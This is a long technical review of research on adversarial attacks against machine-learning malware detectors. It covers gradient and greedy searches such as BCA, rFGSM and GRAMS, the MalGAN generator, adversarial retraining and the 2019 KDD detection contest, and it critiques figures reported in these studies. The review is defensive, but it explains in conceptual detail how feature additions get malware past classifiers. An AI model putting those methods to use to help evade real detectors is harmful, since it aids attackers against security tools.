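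Even 35.0% is a lower bound on what an addition-only attacker could achieve. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues later used a greedy search to beat purely gradient-based methods on the same 22,761 features (*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*, 2020). On Android, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi got 99.45% of malware past an rFGSM-trained network when they set no limit on changes.

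Most differences in the table are far too large to come from the choice of test files. With 3,800 malware samples, the margin of error for a rate of 35% is about 1.5 points. Variation between training runs is harder to judge, because the script in ALFA-group's repository trains each network only once, with a fixed random seed. The code also picks the final version of each network by its loss on benign files and on malware attacked with the same search used in training, so it can't favor a version for resisting other attacks.

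### Why BCA was so weak

BCA got 41.7% of malware past the undefended network, while every other attack got 99.7% past it. The cap of 50 additions does not by itself explain the gap, because the Grosse attack has the same cap.

The two searches are almost identical. Let p be the benign probability. BCA follows ∇p/(1 − p), the gradient of the malware loss −ln(1 − p). The Grosse attack in the released code follows ∇p/p, the gradient of ln p. Both are positive multiples of ∇p, so apart from numerical error they rank the absent features in the same order. The main difference is that the Grosse attack ignores features that are already present, whereas BCA may select one that belongs to the original malware and then get stuck, as in the five-feature example. This is the most likely cause of BCA's poor results, though the team didn't test it.

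If the search often gets stuck at or near x, that would also explain why BCA training protected against nothing else. The search would mostly return barely altered malware, so the training would differ little from ordinary training.

The Android tests by Podschwadt and Takabi fit this explanation. On their small dataset with 330 permission features, BCA raised the undefended network's evasion rate only from 11.7% to 13.7%, while an attack that adds the most influential absent feature at each step reached 100%. BGA didn't raise the rate at all, although it had been as strong as any attack on the Windows files. Part of the reason may be that its threshold, about 1/18 of the gradient's length for 330 features, is much harder to pass when the feature list is short. BGA also failed with 500 DREBIN features.

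Random rounding did not change the strength of the attack in those tests. dFGSM and rFGSM both reached 100% on the small dataset and 15% on DREBIN. The advantage of rFGSM in 2018 therefore seems to come from the variety of training samples it makes, not from a stronger attack.

A dFGSM-trained network also did much better on the small Android dataset than on Windows files. All four maximizers had evasion rates between 3.9% and 7.8%, and the Grosse attack reached 27.5%, compared with 99.2% on Windows files. With 330 features, training can miss far fewer ways to evade the network, but the test set is too small to show whether dFGSM training works better in general on short feature lists.

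### Counting the vectors seen in training

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also wanted a number that would indicate robustness during training, before anyone ran an attack. They call regions where the network has seen no examples, and where its answers are therefore unreliable, blind spots. Their blind-spot covering number measures how much of S(x) a search A has visited:

N(A) = average over programs of y × |S*_A(x)| / 2^(m − number of 1s in x)

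The label y is 0 for benign programs, so only malware counts. The term |S*_A(x)| is the number of different altered versions of x that the search made during training, and the denominator is the size of S(x).

This number is practically zero for every search, because 150 epochs produce at most 150 altered versions of a malware sample, a tiny fraction of S(x). The team instead reported the number of distinct malware vectors, original or altered, used to train each network, divided by the number for ordinary training.

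To avoid storing every vector, they used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For each vector, the filter computes several positions in the row. If the bits there are all 1 already, it counts the vector as a repeat. Otherwise, it sets them to 1. The filter always detects a repeat, but it occasionally misclassifies a new vector as one, so the count may be slightly too low.

| Trained with | Relative number of distinct vectors | Highest evasion rate |
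|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 99.2% |
| Grosse attack | 1.6 | 69.3% |
| BCA | 1.0 | 99.5% |
| Unaltered files | 1.0 | 99.7% |

The team concluded that higher coverage goes with greater robustness. The two columns mostly agree, but there are only six networks, and the dFGSM network is out of order.

The measure's basic weakness is that it counts vectors whether or not they are useful. A search that switched on random features would produce a new vector almost every time and score very high. Yet when Podschwadt and Takabi added features at random, the attack got no extra malware past the undefended network on the small dataset and almost none on DREBIN. Al-Dujaili and colleagues themselves note that the number doesn't capture where the altered vectors lie relative to benign programs, and so can't be used to predict the effect on false alarms or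 missed malware.

The published coverage figures may have a more serious problem. ALFA-group's code compares vectors by their printed text, and NumPy, the library that prints them, by default shortens any list of more than 1,000 numbers to the first three and last three. The code would then count two vectors as the same if they agreed on those six features, so no search could score more than 64 distinct vectors. Unless the team changed this setting for the published runs, the coverage figures describe only six of the 22,761 features.

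### Loss landscapes and decision maps

In *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, the same four researchers (Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues, 2018) then looked for visible signs of robustness in the networks they had already trained. Their test results had ranked the networks, from most to least robust, as rFGSM, BGA, dFGSM, BCA and the undefended network. They asked whether plots based on the training data would show the same order.

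They first tracked the loss on a single malware sample during each search. The loss rose steeply on the undefended network and stayed much lower on the trained networks. When they ran rFGSM against the network trained with it, the loss rose during the fractional steps, but the changes were so small that rounding removed them and the search returned the original sample. A low training loss can therefore mean that the network has learned to keep the fractions small, which wouldn't stop an attack that flips whole bits.

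Next they started each search from 200 random points in S(x), again for one malware sample. The losses stayed close to 0 on the rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM networks, while the BCA network resisted only BCA. This resembles the test with 100,000 starting points that Mądry and colleagues used for images, but is much weaker evidence. A random point in S(x) has about half of the absent features switched on, or some 11,000, so the starting points are far from the vectors an attacker reaches with 50 additions. The dFGSM network passed this test even though the Grosse attack evades that network 99.2% of the time.

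The loss landscape plots show what happens to the loss when the network's parameters change, not its input. Huang and colleagues picked two random directions δ and η, scaled them to the size of the parameters, and plotted the average loss at

θ + aδ + bη, with a and b from −2 to 2.

Earlier work had linked a flat landscape around θ to good performance on new data in ordinary training, and the team wanted to know if flatness was also linked to resistance to new attacks. The landscapes of the rFGSM, BGA and dFGSM networks were flat and smooth when altered malware from all four searches was included, while those of the BCA and undefended networks were chaotic. Flatness therefore distinguished the three better networks from the two worse ones, but couldn't be used to rank those three.

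It was also less useful when the plot included only malware altered by the attack used to train the network, which is all a trainer would normally have. The paper is inconsistent about the BCA network here. The text describes a small bump that could serve as a warning, while a caption calls the landscape flat and states that such flatness doesn't imply robustness.

The last tool was a self-organizing map, which arranges feature vectors on a flat grid so that similar ones are close together. The team colored each of the 2,500 grid cells by the benign probability the network assigned to it, then marked where benign files, malware and altered malware fell. They saw one altered sample near the boundary between the two classes for the rFGSM network, about three for BGA and about seven for dFGSM. For the BCA network, altered samples lay well inside the benign region.

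This order matches the test results, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the position of altered malware relative to the boundary is a better sign of robustness than flatness. But the evidence for ranking the best three networks is weak, because it consists of counts of one, three and seven on maps that reduce 22,761 dimensions to two. The maps also include no samples from the Grosse attack, the only one of the five that got more than 7% of the malware past the rFGSM network.

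## Greedy multi-bit search and the 2019 detection contest

The best network that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained in 2018 missed 35.0% of malware under the Grosse attack. In 2019, two of them, Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly, invited other teams to find stronger attacks and better defenses. Their Robust Malware Detection Challenge was part of a workshop at KDD, a data mining conference. A team from Delft University of Technology entered a new search method, GRAMS (greedy random accelerated multi-bit search), and won both tracks, according to TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, though it shared first place in the defense track. Verwer and colleagues, who include both the organizers and the winning team, wrote the main account of the contest.

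### The rules

Entrants received feature vectors rather than programs. The training set had 30,400 vectors, half of them malware, and attackers had another 3,800 malware vectors to alter. Each vector had 22,761 bits. The vector length and counts match those of the 2018 experiment, so the contest probably reused the same collection.

Defenders submitted a trained neural network, and attackers submitted altered versions of the 3,800 malware vectors. Attackers could switch on any number of features but couldn't switch any off. The organizers chose this rule because, without the source code, nobody could check whether removing a function had damaged the malware.

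Neither side knew what the other would submit. Attackers couldn't compute gradients on their targets or even query them, so they had to attack a substitute network and hope the results would transfer, meaning the same vectors would also evade the targets.

ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge* describes a simpler evaluation than the one that took place. The organizers planned to measure each defense's F1 score against the strongest of several attacks, and each attack's evasion rate on one secret network. Instead, they ran all four submitted attacks against all five submitted defenses. MIT Lincoln Laboratory held a separate malware challenge the same year, for which Li, Li and colleagues (2020) developed the defense in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*.

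### How GRAMS searches

The searches from 2018 either rounded fractional values or flipped bits by a fixed rule. GRAMS uses the gradient only to decide which bits to try, then measures the actual loss after flipping them. For a single malware vector, it works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered vector with k = 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every bit, and set it to 0 for the features that the original malware has.
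3. Take the k bits with the largest remaining gradients, positive or negative. Switch on those with a positive gradient and switch off those with a negative one.
4. If the loss has risen, keep the new vector and double k. Otherwise, return to the old vector and halve k.
5. Repeat from step 2 until k falls below 1.

GRAMS ignores the malware's own features, so it avoids the problem that probably made BCA so weak. In the five-feature detector, where BCA got stuck on feature A, GRAMS would consider only C, D and E. Suppose it starts with k = 1, since the list is so short. It first adds E, which raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.13. With k = 2 it selects E and D, but E is already on, so only D changes and the loss rises to 0.47. With k = 4 it adds C and reaches the true worst vector, with a loss of 0.97. Further attempts change nothing, so k shrinks and the search ends.

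The doubling saves a lot of time on a long list. Five successes in a row flip up to 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248 bits, and BCA would need one step for each. Verwer and colleagues found that a search sometimes needs hundreds of flips before it stops improving, but BCA could make only 50 in 2018.

The gradient's main weakness is that it estimates each bit's effect as if all the others stayed fixed, and halving corrects for this. Switching on 64 features together may lower the loss even if each would raise it alone. If so, GRAMS discards the change and tries the top 32, then the top 16. The search stops when flipping the single top-ranked bit doesn't raise the loss. The team calls this point a local optimum, which is slightly too strong because GRAMS doesn't test the lower-ranked bits, and one of them might still raise the loss.

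During training, GRAMS processes eight files at a time because the software runs much faster on batches. All files in a batch share the same k, which doubles if any of them improves. GRAMS therefore stores the best version of each file separately and returns those versions at the end, even if they come from different steps. A file that needs small changes may get too large a k because another file is still improving. The team left this side effect for later study.

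### Escaping from dead ends

The team called the plain search topk and built two extensions that continue after it has stopped.

The first, topk+, makes random jumps. In each jump, it multiplies each gradient by a random number, then flips between 1 and 20 of the top-ranked bits. It keeps jumping until about ten jumps in a row have failed to improve any row in the batch, then runs the plain search once more. Repeating the whole process would find slightly better vectors, but the team decided the gain wasn't worth the extra time.

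The other extension, topkr, restarts the search from different points. Completely random starting points gave poor results, so the team measured how often each feature occurs in benign training files and switched each one on with that probability. They generated 20,000 vectors this way and kept the 3,800 that at least three of five adversarially trained networks classified as benign. For each malware sample, topkr runs the plain search from the unaltered vector and then from ten of these vectors, with the malware's own features always on. It returns the best result.

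At least three of the five networks classified the other 16,200 vectors as malware, although each feature was about as common in the generated vectors as in real benign files. This is probably because real programs import functions in groups, while the team sampled each feature independently. The networks seem to have learned to classify unfamiliar combinations as malicious, which makes them harder to evade with random additions.

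### The Delft team's own tests

Before choosing their entries, the team trained networks with rFGSM, BGA and the three GRAMS variants, then ran white-box attacks on each. The table gives evasion rates over all malware.

| Trained with | No attack | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 7.2% | 8.0% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 61.7% | 9% |
| BGA | 6.3% | 19.9% | 53.8% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 12% |
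| topk | 5.3% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 22.2% | 11% |
| topk+ | 8.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.8% | 16.0% | 11% |
| topkr | 16.3% | 16.4% | 17.4% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 4% |

Verwer and colleagues report F1 scores but no false-positive rates. The last column follows from the F1 scores if the test set had equal numbers of benign and malicious files, as in 2018.

rFGSM training looks excellent against its own attack, which raised the evasion rate by less than one point, to 8.0%. But topk+ got 63.6% of the malware past the same network. The Grosse attack had already shown in 2018 that rFGSM training left gaps, and a better search found much larger ones. The two experiments trained for different lengths of time, 150 epochs in 2018 and 50 here, so part of the difference from the earlier 35.0% may come from the networks themselves.

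The BGA-trained network did even worse, with an evasion rate of 90.8% under topkr. Random jumps from near the end of the first search got only 62.9% past it, so the higher rate came from topkr's restarts. BGA always starts from the unaltered malware, so training with it probably never covered the regions where topkr starts. Against the rFGSM-trained network, topk+ did slightly better than topkr, so no single search was the strongest against every network.

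Training with topk+ kept the evasion rate at or below 16.0% for every attack in the table. Plain topk training did better against most of the attacks, but its evasion rate under topkr was 22.2%. The team used topkr for its attack entry and topk+ for its defense entry, because it cared most about defending against the strongest attack.

The topkr-trained network is harder to judge. The strongest attack raised its evasion rate by only two percentage points, but the network missed 16.3% of malware before any attack. It also flagged only about 4% of benign files, compared with 11% for the other GRAMS-trained networks. A lower threshold for calling a file malware would have caught more malware but raised more false alarms, so the differences in the table partly reflect thresholds as well as training methods. The restarts also slowed training, and this network completed only 30 epochs instead of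 50.

These numbers are encouraging for GRAMS training, but three of the four attacks belong to the same family as the training method. Every network in the 2018 experiment also resisted the attack it had trained on.

### What the other teams submitted

The entrants published little about their methods, and Verwer and colleagues describe them only briefly. Besides GRAMS, there were four defenses:

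- NNNN and NNWC are neural networks with no negative weights. Switching on a feature can never lower the malware score of such a network, so an addition can't help the attacker.
- AME-AT is an "attentive mixture of experts", which combines several sub-networks.
- RC (random choice) picks at random among the GRAMS variants, rFGSM and BGA. It probably came from the Delft team too, because no other team is known to have had the GRAMS variants.

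*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) and *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) had already applied non-negative networks to malware.

Two of the other three attacks, AGA (Additive GAN Attack) and GwT (GAN with Tips), use generative adversarial networks. In AGA, one network learns to make malware vectors look benign by adding features, while a second learns to distinguish the results from real benign files. The third attack, ENA, adapts the existing elastic-net attack and trains a generator to produce the changes for a whole batch.

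### Evasion in the contest

The organizers also ran rFGSM, BGA and the Grosse attack against each submitted network as white-box baselines. The table shows the highest evasion rate among these three, and then the rates for the submitted attacks, which had no access to their targets.

| Defense | No attack | Best white-box baseline | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
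| AME-AT | 5.8% | 6.3% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RC | 6.8% | 8.5% | 27.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRAMS | 8.0% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NNWC | 10.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NNNN | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table leaves out the rFGSM-trained network that the organizers included for comparison, because its published evasion rates are almost certainly wrong. They are identical to AME-AT's in every column except ENA, yet the two networks' F1 scores differ widely. Under the GRAMS attack, for instance, the paper reports an evasion rate of 44.3% for both networks, but an F1 of 0.519 for the rFGSM-trained network and 0.670 for AME-AT. At that evasion rate, an F1 of 0.519 would require the network to flag 59% of benign files, which is inconsistent with its F1 of 0.921 without an attack.

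The F1 scores of the rFGSM-trained network are consistent with each other and imply a false-positive rate of about 11%. At that rate, an F1 of 0.519 corresponds to about 61% evasion, close to the 61.7% that topkr reached in the Delft team's own tests. The F1 of 0.604 under the Grosse attack corresponds to about 52% evasion, but the published figure is 6.3%. Someone probably copied most of the AME-AT row by mistake.

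| Defense | F1, no attack | Lowest F1, white-box baselines | Lowest F1, submitted attacks | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 11% |
| rFGSM | 0.921 | 0.604 | 0.519 | 11% |
| AME-AT | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.670 | 11% |
| RC | 0.918 | 0.909 | 0.797 | 10% |
| GRAMS | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.922 | 11% |
| NNWC | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.917 | 14% |
| NNNN | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.901 | 20% |

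AME-AT would have looked like one of the best defenses if the organizers had run only the white-box baselines, none of which got more than 6.3% of the malware past it. GRAMS got 44.3% past it without access to the model. A white-box attacker can do everything an attacker without access can, so each baseline must have missed evasive vectors for at least 38% of the malware. The baselines also missed evasive vectors against RC, but for a smaller share of the malware.

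### The tie between GRAMS and NNNN

The original rule ranked defenses by their F1 score against the strongest attack. Under that rule, GRAMS would have won the defense track alone, with a score of 0.895 to NNNN's 0.883. The organizers declared NNNN a joint winner because so little malware evaded it.

Another advantage of NNNN is that its 5.4% evasion rate is the maximum for any addition-only attack on these files. The GRAMS-trained network's 9.7% is only the highest rate that three particular searches achieved. The organizers don't report a white-box GRAMS attack on that network. The closest substitute is the 16.0% from the Delft team's own tests, on a network trained the same way but for less time.

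Verwer and colleagues suggest that someone who needed a malware detector in practice might prefer NNNN because of this guarantee, though they acknowledge the loss in classification performance. NNNN flagged about 20% of benign files, compared with 11% for the GRAMS-trained network. The F1 scores understate this difference because half of the test files were malware. If only a tenth were, the F1 without an attack would be about 0.51 for NNNN and 0.62 for GRAMS. Neither detector would be usable at these false-positive rates without a stricter threshold, which would let more malware through. Seven years later, Herzog and colleagues still report that monotone detectors commonly perform significantly worse when there is no attack.

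NNNN and NNWC differ mainly in how they balance the two kinds of error. NNNN missed 5.4% of malware and flagged 20% of benign files, while NNWC missed 10.8% and flagged 14%. Verwer and colleagues suspect that NNNN missed less malware because its network was about 200 times larger, which may have allowed a finer boundary between malware and benign files. But the two error rates add up to about 25 points for both networks, so a different threshold could explain most of the gap in missed malware.

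### Attacks that helped the defender

AGA and GwT got nearly all malware past the undefended network but none (0.0%) past any of the defended ones. The defended networks missed 5% to 11% of unaltered malware, so the attacks' alterations caused them to detect even the malware they would otherwise have missed.

Verwer and colleagues think that many altered vectors ended up far from any real program, for example with every feature switched on. An undefended network wasn't trained on such vectors and may classify them as benign. A network quickly learns to classify them as malware during adversarial training, and a non-negative network gives the vector of all 1s its highest possible malware score. The contest software included an undefended demonstration network, which would have been a convenient target for the two teams, though the paper doesn't record what they trained against. The result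 mostly shows that an attacker who expects a defended target should train against one, and it is only weak evidence about generators in general.

Even GRAMS and ENA often did worse than no attack. Unaltered malware evaded the GRAMS-trained network, NNWC and NNNN more often than malware altered by any submitted attack. For the two non-negative networks, this follows from their design. The white-box baselines left a sample unchanged when they found no helpful addition, so their evasion rates for these networks equal the rates without an attack.

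The attack track ranked each attack by its lowest evasion rate across the networks. GRAMS's lowest rate was 2.0%, against NNNN. Unaltered malware would have scored 5.4% and won. GRAMS beat ENA, whose lowest rate was 1.6%, by only about 15 of the 3,800 files.

The ranking is based only on each attack's worst result. GRAMS had an average evasion rate of 16.4% across the five submitted defenses, compared with 8.6% for ENA and 7.4% for unaltered malware. An attacker who can try several products, or who needs to get past only one common detector, would care more about GRAMS's 44.3% evasion rate against AME-AT than its 2.0% against NNNN.

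### What nine entries can establish

With 3,800 malware files, the margin of error for an evasion rate near 5% is about 0.7 percentage points, so the contest measured these particular networks fairly precisely. It also provides counterexamples, since one successful blind attack is enough to show that AME-AT is not robust.

Broader claims rest on very few cases. Each defense is a single trained network, and at least two of the five used GRAMS in training. Two of the four attacks failed completely against every defense, so the evidence that a network resists unknown attackers comes only from the other two, GRAMS and ENA. For the GRAMS-trained network, one of these is from the same family as the method used to train it.

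Verwer and colleagues conclude that attacks seem not to transfer between defenses, and consider this good news for malware detection, though they ask for further study. Their own results are more mixed, since the GRAMS attack transferred well to AME-AT, RC and the rFGSM-trained network, but poorly to the other three. Its evasion rate against topk+ training fell from 16.0% in the team's tests to 4.7% in the contest. Part of that drop comes from not knowing the target, but the team also used more computing time to train the submitted network, and the two effects can't be separated using the contest results.

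Resistance to attackers who don't know the defense is also weak evidence of resistance to those who do. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses published at leading machine learning conferences, even though the researchers who proposed them had tried to test each one with attacks adapted to it. The attackers in the KDD contest didn't know the defense, so they posed a much easier test.

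A later contest for Android detectors, *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* (Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues), was stricter in several ways. It had separate tracks for altered malware and for changes in apps over time. According to *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the feature-space track excluded any detector with a false-positive rate above 1%. The attack could query each detector for its scores and change up to 25, 50 or 100 features, including some removals.

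Their own entry won that track. It runs two networks in sequence, both trained with a search that, like GRAMS, selects the features with the largest gradients. It detected 78.3% of unaltered malware, 43.3% after 25 changes and 19.9% after 100. The runner-up detected 5.4% after 100 changes. These detection rates are far lower than those in the KDD results, but the data, features and attacks were different. Every network in the KDD evaluation also had an implied false-positive rate of about 10% or more, so none would have qualified for the Android contest without a much stricter threshold.

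## Retraining against generators that learn which features to add

Two attacks in the 2019 contest used neural networks that learn to add features. Both failed against every defended detector, and neither had access to those detectors' answers. MalGAN, the best-known generator, does use a detector's answers. Hu and Tan (2017) introduced it in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* and tested what happens when a defender retrains on its output and the attacker then retrains the generator.

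### How MalGAN works

MalGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), like those two contest entries. One network, the generator, alters the malware. The other learns to imitate the detector under attack rather than to tell generated samples from real ones, so Hu and Tan call it the substitute detector. They assume that the attacker knows the feature list and can find out how the detector classifies any program, but knows nothing about the detector's type or parameters.

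The generator takes the malware's feature vector m, which has 160 bits, and a noise vector z of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. The noise allows it to produce different additions for the same malware. Its output o has one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. MalGAN switches on every feature whose number exceeds 0.5 and merges the result with the original:

m′ = m OR [o > 0.5]

As in the 2018 searches, the OR makes this an addition-only attack.

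The threshold can't be part of the training, because a small change in o, say from 0.60 to 0.59, doesn't change any bit. The gradient through the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the generator couldn't learn from it. During training, the substitute receives a vector with fractions instead:

G(m, z) = max(m, o), taken feature by feature.

If the malware lacks a feature, the maximum is o, and the gradient reaches the generator. If the malware already has the feature, the maximum is 1 whatever the generator outputs, so no gradient passes. For m = (1, 0, 0, 0) and o = (0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), training uses (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6) and the finished attack uses (1, 1, 0, 1). Hu and Tan call the function smooth. It has a kink where m and o are equal, but training never reaches it because m is always 0 or 1 and o is always strictly between them.

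MalGAN keeps the malware's own features on throughout, whereas dFGSM restores them only after its last step. MalGAN still trains on fractional feature values and rounds them to 0 or 1 for the attack, which can discard some of what it has learned.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The generator alters a batch of malware.
2. The detector labels the altered malware and a batch of benign programs.
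3. The substitute trains to reproduce the detector's labels, whether or not they are correct.
4. The generator trains to lower the malware probability that the substitute assigns to its output.

If D(x) is the substitute's malware probability, the two losses are

L_D = −(average of ln(1 − D(x)) over programs the detector calls benign) − (average of ln D(x) over programs it calls malware)

L_G = average of ln D(G(m, z)) over malware and noise.

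### Detection before and after the attack

Hu and Tan collected about 180,000 programs, 30% of them malware, and recorded which of 160 system API functions each one calls. They used MalGAN to attack six detectors. In one test, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs. In another, each trained on a different 40%. The table gives detection rates on the remaining 20%, calculated as 100% minus the evasion rate.

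| Detector | Before, shared data | After, shared data | Before, separate data | After, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
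| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

Separate training data made little difference. Hu and Tan think the tree-based detectors did slightly better because their structure differs most from that of the substitute, a neural network.

They also tried the attack by Grosse and colleagues on the random forest, using gradients from a substitute network. The forest still detected 91.0% of the test malware. Updating the substitute on the altered samples at each step reduced detection to 46.2% on the training malware, but only to 90.1% on the test malware. MalGAN also worked on new malware, possibly because it uses one generator for every sample, which therefore learns additions that work for nearly all of them.

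The attack requires many queries to the detector. MalGAN's share of the training data contained about 32,000 malware samples, and detection by the random forest approached zero only around the 40th epoch. If the generator alters each sample once per epoch, it makes about 1.3 million queries on altered malware. A real detector takes files as input, so the attacker would also need an actual program for each query. A vendor that runs its detector on its own servers could notice or limit these queries, but it could not if the attacker had a copy of the detector.

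### One round of retraining

Hu and Tan tested retraining only on the random forest. After they retrained it on MalGAN's output, it detected 100% of the generated samples, including those made from test malware. They then trained the generator against the new forest, and detection fell to 0% within one epoch. They alternated the two steps ten times and got the same result each time.

Both numbers make sense if the generator adds similar features to most malware, as the attack by Grosse and colleagues did. A forest can then detect the generator's whole output by learning one combination of added features. To evade the forest again, the generator only has to switch to another combination, which is much easier than learning to evade a detector from scratch. The 100% therefore measures how well the forest recognizes the features that one generator tends to add.

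Hu and Tan don't report the false-positive rate after retraining or say whether they kept samples from earlier rounds in the forest's training data. If they didn't, the forest may have stopped detecting old feature combinations as it learned new ones, and ten rounds of retraining would then be little better than one.

Hu and Tan conclude that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work under these conditions. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from one kind of detector with 160 features and an attacker who may add any number of them. They also didn't test adversarial training against a generator that keeps changing.

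### Far more additions than necessary

Hu and Tan don't report how many features MalGAN adds, but Podschwadt and Takabi do. On their small Android dataset, MalGAN changed an average of 164 of the 330 features, yet it evaded the undefended network less often than JSMA, which changed only 14. With 500 DREBIN features, MalGAN changed 227, and the network detected every altered sample, although it missed 5.6% of unaltered malware. The generator had trained against a different network, so these results show how well its output transfers. A generator trained against the network being tested might have done better.

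The generator's loss helps explain the excess because it has no penalty for added features. If p is the substitute's malware probability and s is the corresponding logit, the derivative of ln p with respect to s is 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when p is near 0. Training therefore continues to strongly favor adding benign-looking features even after the malware evades detection.

Attackers don't need to add that many features. In *Adversarial Samples on Android Malware Detection Systems for IoT Systems*, an attack that added fewer than three permission features on average succeeded more than 80% of the time in all ten experiments. In *Adversarial attacks on mobile malware detection*, Shahpasand, Hamey and colleagues (2019) limited how much a GAN could change each Android sample, and the samples still evaded detection in 99% of attempts.

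A detector trained on malware with 200 added features may learn little about malware with only three added features. This is probably why Al-Dujaili and colleagues' dFGSM-trained network failed against the Grosse attack.

Another criticism is that Hu and Tan's second test gave the attacker and the detector different training programs but the same feature list, so the attacker knew which features the detector used. A later version, Improved MalGAN, gives them different API lists and trains on a single malware sample, according to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023). *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports that longer feature lists improved both the detectors and the attack, so a longer list is not a defense in itself.

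Screening the input before it reaches the detector helps for a while. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) reports that a "firewall" in an Android detection system makes MalGAN less effective, but it also describes a successor to MalGAN that trains its generator against the firewall and the detector together.

### Improved generators and what retraining on them achieved

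Several successors replace the logarithm in the generator's loss with a square, ½p². Its derivative with respect to the score is p²(1 − p), so at p = 0.01 the push toward a lower score is 10,000 times weaker than with ln p. In principle, this should reduce needless additions. The usual reason for the change, though, is that MalGAN's training is unstable and GANs can suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same output for every input. The outputs of a collapsed generator would be especially poor examples for retraining.

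In *LSGAN-AT*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2021) combined the squared loss with larger networks and used the resulting samples to train a detector on 128 API features. They also tested whether training on one generator's samples helps a detector catch another's. The table shows the share of evasive samples that each detector caught. PGD is a gradient attack, and TRADES is an adversarial training method from image recognition.

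| Detector trained with | LSGAN samples | MalGAN samples | PGD samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSGAN | 65.3% | 52.2% | 69.5% |
| MalGAN | 40.9% | 51.5% | 64.9% |
| TRADES | 51.8% | 51.9% | 68.5% |

The LSGAN-trained detector did 13 points worse on MalGAN samples than on LSGAN samples, and the MalGAN-trained detector did 11 points worse on LSGAN samples than on MalGAN samples. This fits the idea that detectors learn patterns specific to the generator they are trained against. But the MalGAN-trained detector caught more PGD samples than MalGAN samples, so the strength of each attack matters as well.

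The evidence has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues collected 6,090 files, but their published error rates match a test set of only 274 malicious and 89 benign ones. They say the benign files came from AndroZoo, an archive of Android apps, but the features are Windows functions. The 65.3% also depends heavily on using 128 features, a number the team chose partly because the detector caught only 38% to 54% of evasive samples with 32, 64, 256 or 265. They give no false-positive rate for the hardened detectors, and even their ordinary neural network flagged 13.5% of benign files.

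In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) added a network that learns to distinguish generated samples from benign ones, so the generator has to fool two networks at once. They repeated Hu and Tan's alternation with 20,000 Windows programs and three generators. After five rounds of retraining, every detector caught 100% of the samples from the generator it had trained on. The table shows detection rates after the researchers retrained each generator.

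| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.3% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.9% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| AdaBoost | 0.0% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0% | 100% | 43.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | 14.7% | 11.1% | 87.3% |

Most detectors lost most of their gains, but detection collapsed less completely than in Hu and Tan's test. Two detectors withstood Mal-LSGAN entirely, perhaps because the generator failed. It trained for only five more epochs, and the same two types of detector caught almost none of the retrained Mal-D2GAN's samples.

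Their version of MalGAN was also weaker than the original. Before any retraining, the random forest caught 31.8% of its test samples, compared with 0.19% in Hu and Tan's 2017 paper. They trained the generator for 20 epochs, about half as many as Hu and Tan's needed. Wang and colleagues also got weaker results from MalGAN, with detection rates from 10% to 74%, so the near-perfect evasion Hu and Tan reported seems to depend on the training setup.

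Hoang and colleagues report a similar result on Android. Their generator, AAGAN, evaded detection 99% of the time at first and 89% of the time after five rounds of retraining. Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) report more success for the defender in *Can Machine Learning Model with Static Features be Fooled*, where they used a GAN to harden detectors against their own addition-only attacks and improved detection by up to 50%.

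Retraining's effect on performance on unmodified samples is harder to establish because few of these studies report it. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (2025), which applies MalGAN's design to detectors that represent apps as graphs, reports slightly lower accuracy after retraining.

Some recent work trains the attacker on programs instead of feature vectors. *How to train your antivirus* (Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to harden a model from a commercial antivirus company. *REPLICANT* (2026) also uses learned policies, both to evade detectors and to harden them.

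### A language model chooses the features

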